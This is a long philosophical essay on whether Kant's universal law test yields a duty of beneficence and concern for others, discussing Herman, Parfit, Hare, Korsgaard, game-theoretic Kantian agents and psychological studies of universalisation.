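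The hardest case for Herman is someone she calls the "negative Stoic", who will give up any end that turns out to require help. She replies that he must put independence above everything else he values whenever they conflict, and must be able to justify this to himself. He also does not control the circumstances he will face. He might even need help to resist a strong temptation to accept help, in which case his policy would be self-defeating. The blog commentary does not find this reply conclusive, but it does conclude that cutting oneself off from possible help seems unreasonable, whatever one's other ends are.

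Kant's remarks about the Stoic's ambition are mixed. In the *Groundwork* he says that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of inclinations, which are the sources of needs. In a note, the editor contrasts this with a later passage where Kant says that natural inclinations are good in themselves, and that wanting to root them out would be futile, harmful and blameworthy. Even on the later view, the Stoic may be mistaken about how to live but not have a contradictory will.

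Herman's argument probably works against most people who claim to be gamblers. They say they would go without help, but they do not intend to give up the things they would need it for. The argument has less force against someone who means it. People on hunger strike sometimes refuse aid until they die, and they do not seem incoherent, even to those who think they are wrong. A Kantian may say that they violate a duty to preserve themselves, but that duty needs a separate argument. Rawls avoided the problem in another way, by writing "true human needs" into the test.

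### Kant's second attempt

Kant argued for the duty to help again in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). The *Groundwork* had started from the indifferent man's refusal to help, but this argument starts from a maxim that Kant thinks everyone already wills. As Sidgwick summarises it, everyone's self-love includes a desire for other people's love and for their help when in need. Each of us therefore makes himself an end for others and claims that they should contribute to his happiness. Under the universal law test, I can make this claim only in a form that holds for everyone, so I must make other people's happiness my end too.

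This version improves on the first because it does not ask the agent to compare a world of helpers with a world of egoists, so the strong man's calculation is irrelevant. If he expects others to come when he calls, he is already making the claim, and he cannot reserve it for himself. But he may not be making it. He could accept a rope that somebody throws him as good luck, without thinking that anyone ought to throw it. Sidgwick's independent man would not even accept the rope. Kant answers that self-love cannot be separated from the need for others' love, but this is again a claim about what people are like.

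Later in the same book Kant argues that everyone in need wishes for help, and that if someone made his unwillingness to help a universal permission, others would refuse to help him too, or at least be entitled to refuse. The change from a law of nature to a permission weakens the argument. Where people are merely allowed to refuse, some will still help out of kindness, so the man could will the permission without robbing himself of *all* hope of help. A Kantian can reply that he would then be depending on others not to use a freedom he claims for himself, which seems unfair but is harder to call a contradiction.

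Kant concludes that beneficence is a universal duty of human beings because they are "rational beings with needs, united by nature in one dwelling place". This reasonably describes humanity, but not every rational being.

### The agent that needs no help

Suppose an agent can achieve everything it wants by its own powers, in any circumstances it could face. The second premise is false of this agent, because it has no ends for which it might need help. It gives up nothing when it wills universal indifference, since that law would conflict only with a will to receive help, which this agent lacks. The agent need not be hostile to anyone, and it may scrupulously keep its promises.

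No human being is self-sufficient. Every adult depended on others as an infant, and even the healthiest hermit could be injured and need help. But Kant insists that duty holds for all rational beings, so a self-sufficient agent would also be subject to the universal law test, and would pass it while helping nobody.

Herman accepts this. *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* reports her view that the categorical imperative applies to all rational beings but does not give them all the same duties. Rational beings who did not depend on one another as humans do would have no duty of beneficence. Similarly, a tax law can bind every resident even though someone with no income owes nothing. Herman thinks her view is compatible with Kant's refusal to base morality on experience, because he excludes empirical facts only from the foundations of morality, not from its content. The commentary calls the implication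 that such independent beings would have no duty of beneficence "somewhat surprising" and lists it among the difficulties of her account.

Herman's position seems defensible as an interpretation of Kant, since the duty comes from a law that holds for everyone, together with facts about the agents to whom it applies. But Herman, who gives the best-known defence of the argument, allows that a rational agent could obey the universal law test perfectly and owe nobody any help. Universalisability alone therefore does not guarantee concern for human welfare. Her later work also focuses on beings with needs. A review of her book *The Moral Habitat* describes its agents as "free but finite, dependent, embodied".

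A defender might reply that any finite agent could meet a situation beyond its powers, so only a god could be fully self-sufficient. That would make the first kind of self-sufficient agent very rare, but it would not rule out the second kind, which might need help and is willing to go without it. Herman's claim about ends that nobody can give up would rule out this agent only if it held for rational agents as such. Human beings plausibly cannot easily stop caring whether they survive and remain able to act. It is much less clear why an agent would be irrational if it wanted to finish one piece of work, preferred failure to assistance, and had no wish to outlast the attempt. O'Neill's principle doesn't settle the matter either, since this agent wills every means to its end except those the end itself excludes.

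### From "not never" to caring

For ordinary people, then, the argument has considerable force, but its conclusion is modest even where it works. It rules out the maxim of never helping anyone, so it shows only that we must sometimes help.

How much help this requires is hard to say. A maxim of helping only when it involves no sacrifice might seem to fail as well, because the agent could one day need help that requires a sacrifice. Herman resists this conclusion, which would make the duty implausibly demanding. She argues that a person in trouble needs some specific thing, not a sacrifice as such, and that whether providing it takes a sacrifice depends on the circumstances. The commentary points out that one could say the same about help in general, since people always need some specific kind of help. It answers that all help still has to come from another agent. This preserves a difference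 between the two maxims, but the difference would mean little to someone whose only possible rescuer has to risk drowning.

Herman thinks the duty involves more than an occasional good deed. She describes it as a general policy that guides an agent's more specific maxims. An agent who accepts the policy treats another person's need as a claim, which gives them a reason to help, although competing claims may outweigh it. They can recognise such a claim even when they are unable to help. But the policy covers only true needs, the things people require to go on acting as rational agents, so it leaves out much ordinary kindness, such as helping a friend choose a present.

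Kant's argument about the indifferent man does not show that we must have other people's welfare as a final end. It rules out a policy of never helping, but I could reject that policy without adopting the happiness of others as an end. Kant does claim in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that others' happiness is an end everyone must have. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, explain that his duties of virtue are first of all duties to have certain ends, and only secondarily duties to perform certain kinds of action. Herman (2007), in *Obligatory Ends*, treats such ends as a condition of free, rational action.

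A man could accept Kant's argument and respond by helping one stranger every January, chosen by lot. He no longer acts on the maxim of never helping, and he could will that everyone do as he does if he is content to rely on the same kind of lottery when he needs help. Herman would say that he has not recognised anyone's need as a claim on him. She may well be right, but the contradiction in willing universal indifference is not enough to show that she is.

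## Where do an agent's own values enter the test?

The man who helps one stranger every January can pass the universal law test without caring about anybody, because the test starts from his maxim as someone has already formulated it. An agent's own values can enter the test through how it describes what it does, the purpose it acts for, and how it ranks the worlds it imagines when it asks what it could will.

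Suppose two collectors value only shells. They work a beach with a village on it, whose people live by gathering food there. The collectors would get more shells if the village were gone.

### Describing the act

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001) thought that Kant had never explained how to describe an act for the purposes of his test. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she argued that Kant was so strict about lying that it never occurred to him that anyone could relevantly describe a lie as anything but just a lie, for example as "a lie in such-and-such circumstances". She called his rule about universalisable maxims "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description".

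Every act has many true descriptions. Someone who tells a murderer that his intended victim has left town is lying, protecting a friend, and answering a question at his front door. He might be able to will one of these as a law for everyone but not another, and Kant's formula does not determine which belongs in his maxim.

Anscombe makes the same charge against Mill, who did not notice that people could describe acts of murder and theft in other ways. Any theory that judges acts by general principles needs some way of matching acts to principles. But Mill allows people to calculate the particular consequences when the principles conflict or none applies, which Kant rules out. Kantians have taken the problem seriously, and O'Neill devotes the first chapter of *From Principles to Practice* to it.

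The table words one act, clearing the village from the beach, in three ways.

| The collector's maxim | If everyone acts on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When people occupy a place I want, I will drive them out by force, so as to keep its shells for myself | The next person who wants the beach drives the collector out | Fails |
| When huts stand in the way on a beach I am working, I will remove them, so as to reach the shells | People remove such huts everywhere, and the collector, who has no hut there, still reaches the shells | Passes |
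| When exactly forty-one huts stand on a north-facing beach on the third of March, I will remove them, so as to reach the shells | Hardly anyone else is ever in these circumstances | Passes |

All three maxims accurately describe the same morning's work, in which the villagers lose their homes. The first fails on the practical reading of the contradiction, provided somebody is strong enough to drive the collector out.

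The third maxim passes because it is too specific to apply to anyone else. Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a British philosopher who spent much of his book *On What Matters* on Kant's formula, called this the Rarity Objection. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010), a blog post, quotes his example of a man who steals a wallet from a woman who is wearing white, eating strawberries and finishing Spinoza's *Ethics*. The man's maxim is to steal in exactly these circumstances whenever he can. He can will it as a universal law because anyone else is very unlikely ever to have the chance to follow it.

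Kantians can reply that a maxim is the principle the agent really acts on, and that no real thief acts on this one. If a thief would still have taken the wallet had the woman been wearing blue, the colour of her clothes is not part of his maxim. This is a good reply to people who add irrelevant details to their maxims to get a better verdict, and it also answers the case of the forty-one huts.

Unfortunately, the same question supports the collector's second maxim. He would have acted the same way if the huts had been empty, or if they had been piles of driftwood, because he cares only about reaching the shells. So the presence of people is no more part of his maxim than the colour of the woman's dress is part of the thief's. A rule requiring agents to state their maxims honestly therefore allows him to leave the villagers out, since they play no part in his reasons.

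The way a maxim is described can also make a harmless act fail the test. Suppose I swim at six in the morning because the pool is empty then and I want it to myself. If everyone did this, the pool would be packed at six and I couldn't have it to myself. If I restate my maxim as swimming whenever the pool is quiet, it passes, because if everyone looked for a quiet time, I would swim at some other hour or not at all. Most people would say the second maxim is the right one to test, but probably because they already know there is nothing wrong with an early swim.

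### Policies that cover good and bad acts

Some maxims are too broad. One of Kant's own examples, increasing one's wealth by every safe means, can lead someone to do many different things. Parfit calls a maxim "mixed" if acting on it is sometimes wrong and sometimes not. His example in *Responses* (2017) is the Egoist, whose maxim is "do whatever is best for me" and who keeps his promises and pays his debts to protect his reputation. The Egoist could not will that everyone be an egoist, so Kant's formula seems to imply that he acts wrongly when he pays his debts.

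*Parfit’s Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered* (Hoesch and Sticker, 2021) separates three versions of this objection. In the version Parfit uses most, the objection is that the formula condemns plainly permissible acts. Hoesch and Sticker reply that the formula judges maxims and does not directly judge acts, so a Kantian can say that paying the debt was right even though the Egoist's maxim was bad.

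Parfit had foreseen this reply and thought it still condemned too much. When the Egoist puts on warmer clothing, he is again doing what is best for himself, yet he does not seem to act wrongly in any sense. Parfit also imagines a man who rescues a child from a fast river in the hope of a reward, when the danger is so great that nobody has a duty to try. This man surely does nothing wrong either.

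Hoesch and Sticker disagree. They imagine the Egoist taking medicine for a cold and learning that somebody else will die without it. On his maxim, he would take it anyway. The rescuer would have thrown the child into the river if that had offered a better prospect of reward. Each man is therefore prepared to do something terrible, even if the occasion never arises, and he might reasonably feel remorse about this later. Hoesch and Sticker suggest that the rescuer need not give up his maxim altogether, but should seek rewards only when he can do so without violating the rights of others.

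This is persuasive about character, and it gives Kantians a reason to keep judging policies as well as acts. But the repaired maxim refers to other people's rights, so the rescuer needs to know what those rights are and who has them. The collectors could accept a similar condition and still believe that only collectors have rights.

Hoesch and Sticker think a further version of the objection is more serious. If good and bad acts can both follow from one maxim, we may learn nothing from a verdict on the maxim about which acts are permissible. They favour the "Any-Permissible-Maxim Reading", on which, roughly, an act is permissible if someone could do it on some maxim that passes. The Egoist may then pay his debts, since an honest man could do the same on a better maxim. The danger is that nearly every act passes under some description. Unmodified, the reading would permit anyone to clear the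 village, because the maxim about huts that stand in the way passes. Parfit thought the Rarity Objection was decisive against this reading, but Hoesch and Sticker argue that a modified version of the reading can overcome it.

Parfit's own solution was to stop testing policies. Sarkar explains in *Universal Law* that Parfit's reformulated version of Kant's principle does not use the notion of a maxim. Parfit would accept maxims that describe one particular act, but Hoesch and Sticker point out that such a maxim would have to list all the morally relevant properties of the act and its situation. To write that list, we would need to know which properties are relevant, and Anscombe said Kant had failed to tell us this.

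### Learning what to notice

Barbara Herman answers Anscombe with her "rules of moral salience". On her view, the test was never meant to supply its own descriptions of actions. People learn, mostly as children, to notice that a remark would deceive someone, for example, or that a shortcut would put someone in danger. The rules give an agent the categories it needs to state a maxim that the test can properly assess, but they do not tell it what to do.

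A medical student has to learn to read an X-ray before she can apply any rule about when to operate, but nobody thinks this makes the rule empty. Similarly, a person with a normal upbringing who looked at the beach would see that people live there and that clearing it would make them homeless. If he left this out of his maxim, he would be describing the act badly, and to apply the test honestly, he would have to start again with a better description.

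This seems a fair account of how decent people use the test. It also explains why the Rarity Objection strikes most readers as a trick, since nobody learns that strawberries matter to the ethics of theft. But on this account, the agent acquires concern for people through training, before universalising anything. The collectors have been trained too, and they notice at once whether a shell is chipped or from a rare species, but they overlook the villagers much as most people overlook the insects on a building site.

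Herman would say that the collectors have learned the wrong rules, because the right ones rest on a conception of persons as moral agents. If every rational agent must accept that conception, the collectors have made a mistake by their own standards. But the argument for that conception would have to come from outside the universal law test, because the test cannot correct the descriptions it is given.

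### What the maxim is for

On the practical reading, two agents can do the same thing and get different verdicts because their purposes differ, as the saboteur's false promises showed. Suppose a collector strips the beach of every shell because he wants the largest collection on the coast. If all collectors stripped their beaches, none would get ahead of the others, so his maxim fails. Another collector strips the beach because he wants enough shells to decorate a box. He could still decorate the box if everyone stripped beaches, as long as he found a few shells, so his maxim passes.

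The villagers' losses are not part of either purpose. They would matter to the verdict if the collector wanted to sell the villagers his shells, since he would need customers who could afford them. They would also matter if he wanted the villagers to do well. In the first case, he would protect the village for the sake of his sales, and only in the second would he have its welfare as a final end.

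### Ranking the imagined worlds

The agent's ranking of possible worlds is easiest to see when someone writes the test as an equation. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, did this in order to answer a question about evolution. They are economists, and they wanted to know which preferences would survive in a large population whose members meet in pairs and cannot see one another's preferences. They found that evolution favours people who give some weight to their own payoff and some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Such a person has the utility function

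u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

Here x is what the person does, y is what the other person does, and π(x, y) is the payoff to someone who does x when the other does y, so π(x, x) is the payoff if both do x. Alger and Weibull call κ, which lies between 0 and 1, the degree of morality. A person with κ = 0 is the selfish agent of economics textbooks. A person with κ = 1 ignores what the other is doing and chooses whatever would be best if both did it. Alger and Weibull call this person *homo kantiensis* and say that this aim can be viewed as an application of Kant's categorical imperative.

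The economist John Roemer developed a related idea called Kantian equilibrium. In its best-known form, each person chooses how much effort to make, and a set of efforts is an equilibrium if nobody would prefer that everyone's effort change by the same factor. If one collector works six hours a day and the other works three, each asks whether he would gain if both worked, say, a third longer, which would exhaust the beach sooner, rather than whether he would gain by working an extra hour himself. Alger and Weibull give people a new kind of preference, whereas Roemer keeps their preferences the same and changes the question they ask. His approach handles differences between people better. When everyone is alike and has the same options, though, the two approaches agree, since each person picks the option he would like everyone to pick.

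The two collectors on the beach value only shells, and the shell counts here are illustrative. If both strip the beach, each gets 3. If both harvest with restraint and shut the village out, each gets 6. If they do so but leave the village its access, each gets 5, because the villagers disturb some of the shells. If one strips the beach while the other is restrained, the one who strips it gets 8 and the other gets 1.

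The selfish collector strips because he gets more that way whatever his partner does. He gets 8 instead of 6 or 5 if his partner is restrained, and 3 instead of 1 if his partner strips too. The fully Kantian collector compares only the cases in which both do the same thing, which give him 3, 6 and 5. He chooses the 6, so he harvests with restraint and shuts the village out.

He does not need to be fully Kantian to behave like this. Against a partner who harvests with restraint and shuts the village out, stripping is worth 8(1 − κ) + 3κ, which is less than 6 once κ exceeds 0.4. Against a partner who strips, restraint combined with shutting the village out is worth (1 − κ) + 6κ, which is more than 3 once κ exceeds 0.4. A higher degree of morality therefore makes the collectors treat each other better, but they will not open the beach to the village at any value of κ, provided that a restrained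 collector never loses shells by shutting the villagers out.

Now suppose the villagers lose 10 if the collectors strip the beach or shut them out, and each collector gives this loss a weight of w. The table shows how a fully Kantian collector then ranks the three policies.

| Policy that both follow | Shells each | Village's loss | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = 0.1 | Value if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
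| Strip the beach | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Restraint, village shut out | 6 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Restraint, village has access | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Leaving the village its access is worth 5 and shutting it out is worth 6 − 10w, so access is worth more only when w is greater than 0.1. The threshold is low because each collector gains just 1 from the exclusion. If the village stood to lose 2 instead of 10, w would have to be greater than 0.5.

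Universalising can reduce how much the collectors need to care about the village before they leave it access, but it cannot supply that concern if w is zero. Suppose a non-Kantian collector (κ = 0) has a restrained partner who leaves the village its access. He gets 8 − 10w from stripping the beach and 5 from doing as his partner does, so he will strip it unless w is greater than 0.3. At w = 0.2 he would therefore strip the beach, while a Kantian collector with the same concern for the village would leave it open.

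Alger and Weibull's Kantian agent, *Homo kantiensis*, sometimes looks generous even without any such weight. In one of their examples, two people are equally likely to be the rich one, and whoever is rich may give money to the other. When rich, *Homo kantiensis* gives away half the difference in wealth, which leaves them equal, because it counts its own payoff in both positions and extra money is worth more to it when it is poor. If it were certain always to be the rich one, it would give nothing, by the same reasoning. Schopenhauer makes this point about the strong man, who never expects to need help.

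Alger and Weibull stress that morality in their sense is different from altruism, and in one of their examples a Kantian does less for others than a selfish person would. Two people choose between two actions and get nothing if they choose the same one. If they choose differently, whoever took the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. In a certain country everyone always takes the first action, so they all get nothing. A selfish or altruistic visitor would take the second action, which gives him 1 and his host 2. *Homo kantiensis* tosses a coin, because that would be the best policy if everyone followed it. Its host then gets only 1 on average, so the inhabitants would rather meet the selfish visitor.

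The evolutionary result also gives little reason to expect concern for outsiders. The degree of morality that evolution favours equals the extent to which people tend to meet others of their own type. In the model this is one half for siblings and zero where people meet at random. When people can recognise which group someone belongs to, the model predicts a positive degree of morality within groups and none between them. This prediction is about which preferences would survive and has no bearing on what Kant's principle requires. But it suggests that people could become quite good Kantians towards members of their own group without treating outsiders the same way.

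### Is willing the same as ranking?

Many Kantians would object that none of this is about Kant, because his formula tests what an agent *can* will without contradiction, while *homo kantiensis* chooses what would give it the highest payoff. O'Neill has long criticised versions of the test based on what everybody or somebody wants, since they make morality depend on what people happen to desire. Kleingeld's reading of the test as one of possibility supports the same objection. An agent that could consistently will either of two laws may act on either maxim, even if one law would give it more shells.

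This seems right as an interpretation of Kant, and the difference affects the verdicts. The equation requires the collectors to shut the village out, while Kant's test would at most permit it. The equation also always rules out stripping the beach, because 3 is less than 6. Kant's test rules it out only if stripping would defeat the collector's purpose or conflict with something else he must will, and it may do neither for a man who wants a few shells for his box. *Homo kantiensis* is stricter than Kant in this respect, so the name is a little misleading.

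However, the objection doesn't help the village. Without the ranking, the collectors still have a maxim of harvesting with restraint and keeping other people off the beach. If every collector does the same on the beach where he works, the maxim still serves its purpose, and no collector loses a beach he is using. To find a contradiction in the will, a Kantian would have to show that the collectors must also will something that only the villagers can give them, but the collectors want nothing from the villagers.

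Kant may also be unable to do without ranking possible worlds. Sidgwick's strong man compared a world of helpers with a world of egoists and preferred the egoists. Herman answered that agents have some ends they cannot give up, so their willing does not depend on such a comparison. This works for agents that have those ends and might need help with them. For any other agent, the second stage of the test depends only on what that agent happens to want.

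### How people universalise

Ordinary people do use a test of this kind, and psychologists have studied what they put into it. The main example in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) is a lake where twenty holidaymakers fish. A powerful new hook comes on sale. Up to a certain number of people can use it without any effect, but if more do, the fish population collapses. The researchers call this a threshold problem. It is useful because one person using the hook harms nobody, so the actual results of that person's act give no reason to condemn him.

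Their version of the question is "What if everyone felt free to do that?" They prefer this to "What if everyone did that?", which would make it wrong to be a dentist. Most people have no wish to be dentists, so the freedom to become one does no harm. The model therefore depends on the number of "interested parties", the people who would do the act if they thought it permissible. If that number is n and U(n) is the resulting welfare, the probability that someone judges the act acceptable is

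1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β)),

where τ measures how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgment and β measures a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. In plain terms, people disapprove more as universal freedom to do the act would make things worse than universal restraint.

In one experiment, about 600 adults judged whether it was acceptable for a man called John to use the hook, or to do something similar in a story about mushrooms, birds, rabbits or clams. They learned that nobody else would do it. When nobody else was interested, 76% found John's act acceptable. When everyone else was interested but had decided against it, 44% did. In a further experiment with 250 adults, everyone was interested, and the researchers varied whether there was a threshold. The act was acceptable to 93% of people when any number could use the hook safely, and to 51% when too many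 users would destroy the fishery.

These differences are large, but only a minority of people seem to have been universalising. When the researchers asked each of 350 adults to judge John's act with several numbers of interested parties, 55% approved every time and 18% disapproved every time. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the point where the fish stock would collapse. The researchers also excluded many people for failing control questions, including half of the 700 they recruited for this experiment, so the percentages apply to people who understood and accepted a rather artificial story.

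Children showed a weaker form of the pattern. The researchers told 185 children, aged four to eleven, stories such as one about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to approve if no other child wanted a stone. But most of those who heard two stories gave the same answer to both. Only 14% changed their answer in the predicted direction, while 6% changed it in the opposite direction.

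The experiment most relevant to human welfare tested whose interests people consider. In this version of the story, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil. If everyone on the lake uses the oil, the fish die, but John's business does just as well. On the practical reading, John's maxim should pass, because universal use would not defeat his purpose, as a separate group of participants agreed. Yet 71% of people approved of his using the oil when the fishermen were not interested in using it, and only 42% when they were. People evidently considered the effects on the fishermen as well as on John.

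This is encouraging, because it suggests that people who universalise usually count other people's losses, but it gives no evidence that universalising makes them do so. The welfare function U is an input to the model, so someone has to decide whose welfare it includes before the comparison begins. Levine and colleagues include everyone who uses the lake. The death of the fish matters in their model only because people lose their catch, and including the fish's welfare would change the results. If U included only the two collectors, shutting out the village would pass the test.

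The description problem also arises here. The researchers ask whether, if John uses the hook on 17 July, the rule is that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may, or that everybody may on 17 July. They leave this open, along with what kind of reasoning people are doing. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of research in this area, treats universalising as a way of working out what all the members of a community, or of humanity, could agree to. This fits the tour boat result well, but it also requires deciding first who is a party to the agreement.

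Imagining a world in which everyone feels free to break a rule is also difficult. *How do People Universalize?* uses the example of queue-jumping. To picture a world where nobody respects queues, an observer would have to work out what each person would do if they expected everyone else to push in too. The study compares people's judgments with simulations that use simpler and more elaborate kinds of planning. Even two people who apply the same values to the imagined world might therefore picture it differently.

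### Hidden values

*The Categorical Imperative Obscures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, generalises these observations. It paraphrases Kant's principle as "Act as if you were following norms that should apply universally" and argues that the word "should" hides the difficult part. Its example is a Babyeater, a member of an imaginary species that thinks eating babies is good. The Babyeater follows this norm and is happy to see others adopt it. A human objects that such a norm could not be universal, but the Babyeater finds the human's refusal to eat babies just as outrageous. According to the post, the principle tacitly relies on each agent's values without weighing them against anyone else's.

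This is partly unfair to Kant. The word "should" comes from the paraphrase, while Kant asks only what an agent can will. The post also goes too far in claiming that even the smallest difference in values reduces the principle to following one's own moral intuitions. A borrower who makes false promises fails the test whether he wants the money for medicine or for shells. But the post is right that an agent can apply the principle sincerely without changing its own values, and that the principle's impartial language makes this easy to miss, as when the collector who says "I could will that everyone harvest as I do" sounds as if he has considered everybody.

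One commenter replied that moral disagreements are not always about values. People who disagree about a maxim should first check whether they have the same circumstances in mind, then whether they expect the same consequences, and only then compare how they value those consequences. This is sensible advice and would settle many human quarrels early, but it would not settle the one on the beach. The collectors could accept everything the villagers said about the circumstances and the consequences, including the loss of 10, and still give that loss no weight.

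## Can a consistent agent with inhuman values pass the test?

The British philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) built a theory of ethics around the idea that someone who ignores other people's losses, as the shell collectors did, has never really imagined being in their place. He also described a person who does imagine it and does not change his mind.

### The fanatic

Hare held that moral judgments are universal prescriptions. Like commands, they tell someone what to do, but anyone who makes one must make the same judgment about every situation with the same properties, including those in which the people involved have swapped places. Hare thought this followed from the meaning of "ought". *Richard M Hare*, a profile on a website about utilitarianism, says that he considered Kant's view the closest to his own, although he found the categorical imperative vague and Kant's examples misleading.

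In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagines a creditor who considers sending his debtor to prison but also owes money to someone else. If he says he ought to imprison his debtor, he must also say that his own creditor ought to imprison him. He does not want that, so he cannot sincerely make the judgment. The same is true even if he has no creditor, because the judgment covers imaginary cases too.

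The argument works because the man wants to stay out of prison. In 1963 Hare conceded that this kind of argument could not refute a fanatic, such as a Nazi who thinks that all Jews should die and sincerely wills his own death if he turns out to be a Jew. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008), a blog post, explains that the constraint forbids you to approve of hurting someone unless you also endorse being hurt in their situation. The fanatic does endorse this, so he satisfies the constraint. Hare still thought that very few people would remain fanatics once they had seriously imagined being the victim.

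The fanatic seems to pass Kant's test as well. His maxim is to kill Jews in order to rid the world of them. If everyone acted on this maxim, killing would still be possible and his purpose would be achieved sooner, so there is no contradiction in conception on the practical reading. For there to be a contradiction in the will, the law would have to take from him something he must will. The obvious candidate is his own life, but he is prepared to give that up, as a hunger striker is.

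A selfish person often finds the test harder to pass than a fanatic does, because if everyone acted as he does, he would have competitors for what he wants. A fanatic wants the world to be a certain way and doesn't mind who makes it that way, so he would gain helpers if everyone acted as he does. This is an uncomfortable feature of the test, since people have done many of the worst things in history for the sake of a cause.

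### Hare's route to utilitarianism

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that even the fanatic would have to take his victims' preferences into account if he thought clearly enough. One of his examples is a driver who wants to move somebody's bicycle to make room for his car.

If the driver judges that he ought to move the bicycle, he must prescribe the same thing for an imaginary case in which he is the cyclist and has the cyclist's preferences. To judge that case properly, he has to know what it is like to be the cyclist. Hare claims that the driver cannot fully know this without coming to prefer, as strongly as the cyclist does, that nobody move the bicycle in the imaginary case. The driver now has two conflicting preferences of his own, and he settles the conflict in favour of the stronger, as he would when choosing between two things he wanted for himself.

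Suppose the driver's wish to park has a strength of 4 and the cyclist's wish to leave the bicycle where it is has a strength of 3. Then the driver should move the bicycle. But if parking there would also block a neighbour's gate, and she objects with a strength of 2, he should not move it, because 4 is less than 3 + 2. Someone who reasoned like this about everybody his act affected would always prescribe whatever best satisfied people's preferences on balance, a view called preference utilitarianism.

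The fanatic can then keep his judgment only if his desire for a world without Jews is stronger than all his victims' desires put together. Hare thought no real person's desire would be so strong. If somebody's were, preference utilitarianism would imply that his judgment was right.

Universalisability supports only the first step of this argument, and the fanatic already accepts that step. He is willing to die if he turns out to be a Jew, which shows that he applies his judgment to every case, whatever his own place in it. The argument threatens his position only because it includes the claim that anyone who fully understands a preference will acquire a matching one.

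This claim is doubtful. A recovering addict might instruct his family never to give him the drug again, however much he begs for it. He knows exactly how strong the craving will be, and for that reason he refuses to give it equal weight. The fanatic can likewise refuse to give equal weight to the wishes he would have as a victim. Hare could reply that the addict is protecting his other preferences, which may be stronger over a whole life. That is probably true of most addicts, but an addict can reject the craving without first weighing it against those preferences.

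Hare also held that thinking of an imagined person as "me" already means caring whether that person gets what he wants. This is plausible for human beings, but an agent that wanted only to prove theorems might care about its own future only as a means to more theorems. It could represent the cyclist's wishes perfectly, imagine having them itself, and still not want anything for the cyclist. Hare's argument therefore seems to add a concern for preferences to universalisability. It starts from each person's concern that their own preferences be satisfied and extends it to everyone else's preferences.

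Hare also admitted that an amoralist, who makes no moral judgments at all, can avoid the argument without contradiction. He answered mainly with prudential reasons for bringing people up to be moral.

### Who the law covers

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard makes the more ambitious argument that every agent must value other people simply because it is an agent. If the argument succeeds, an agent that places no value on people cannot be consistent, whatever else it wants.

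Korsgaard begins with reflection. Human beings, unlike other animals, can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. To answer, a person needs some principle for deciding which desires to act on. Nothing outside a free will can impose this principle on it, and for Kant even the person's own desires count as outside. The will must therefore give itself a law, and the only requirement on the principle it chooses is that it be a law. Korsgaard takes this to be the content of the categorical imperative.

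She then distinguishes, as Kant did not, between the categorical imperative and the moral law. The categorical imperative requires us to act only on maxims we could will to be laws. The moral law is stricter, because it allows only maxims that every rational being could accept as part of a workable scheme of cooperation. Her argument about free will supports only the categorical imperative, which does not settle whom the law has to cover. A "wanton" treats each desire as a reason when it arises, so his law covers only the present moment. An egoist's law covers the interests of his whole life, and other people might live by the law of a family or a nation. The moral law results only if the law covers every rational being.

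This concedes a lot to Hegel and also affects Korsgaard's own 1985 defence of Kant. She says in a note that she had not yet made the distinction when she wrote that essay, and that its arguments show only that the moral law has content.

The universal law test falls between her two principles. The agent must consider what would happen if everyone acted on the maxim, so the test covers more people than the egoist's law does. But the agent wills the maxim alone, without needing anyone else's agreement. The fanatic's maxim can pass this test, although it fails the moral law because his victims could not agree to it.

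Korsgaard uses the idea of a practical identity to get from the categorical imperative to the moral law. A practical identity is a description under which you value yourself and find your life worth living. You might think of yourself as a doctor, a Catholic or somebody's friend. Each identity gives you reasons, and you are obligated to do something when not doing it would mean giving up an identity that matters to you. But identities vary between people and societies, so she grants that the argument is "in one sense empty" at this point.

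She next argues that you could not act for reasons without some practical identity, and that you need one because you are a reflective animal, which is what she means by being human. If you treat any of your identities as a source of reasons, you assume it matters that creatures like you live up to their identities. You must therefore value your own humanity, on which your other identities depend. Similarly, someone who argues that people find their lives meaningless without a community is appealing to what all human beings need, so he can no longer be thinking only as a member of his own community.

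The argument's weak point is the move from needing something to valuing it for its own sake. A singer needs to breathe, but she may value breathing only because it lets her sing. Similarly, an agent might value its capacity to choose only for what that capacity lets it achieve. Korsgaard would answer that the singer's music matters only because the singer has taken it to matter, so she must already value herself as the source of its importance. Someone who thinks music is good whatever anyone chooses can reject this claim about where value comes from. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* examines two of her main arguments and concludes that neither can provide the foundation she needs.

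### Can reasons be private?

Even if I must value my own humanity, it doesn't follow that I must value yours. Korsgaard denies that an appeal to consistency can close this gap. If my humanity makes my desires into reasons, then yours must do the same for your desires, but consistency can only make me admit that your humanity gives *you* reasons, not that it gives me any. She adds that even if the argument worked, it would show that I owe it to myself to treat you well, not that I owe it to you.

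Korsgaard's alternative relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no private language. Suppose I use the sign "S" for a sensation that I can't describe to anyone, and only my inclination to say "S" determines whether I am using it correctly. I could then never be wrong, so "S" would have no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons are like meanings because both involve one party who lays down a law and another who can follow or break it. She thinks that if I can bind myself in this way, I must also be able to bind someone else.

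Korsgaard finds evidence for this in ordinary life. If I call your name and you keep walking, you are ignoring me, and you will probably feel that you owe me an excuse. When a student and a teacher look for a time to meet, they seem to make one decision together, rather than each consulting private reasons and announcing the result. Her main example is a stranger who is tormenting you. You ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realises that he would resent it, and so would think the other person had an obligation to stop. Since he would make this claim simply as a person, he has to recognise the same claim when you make it. He could avoid this only by hearing your words as noise, which is impossible in a language he knows.

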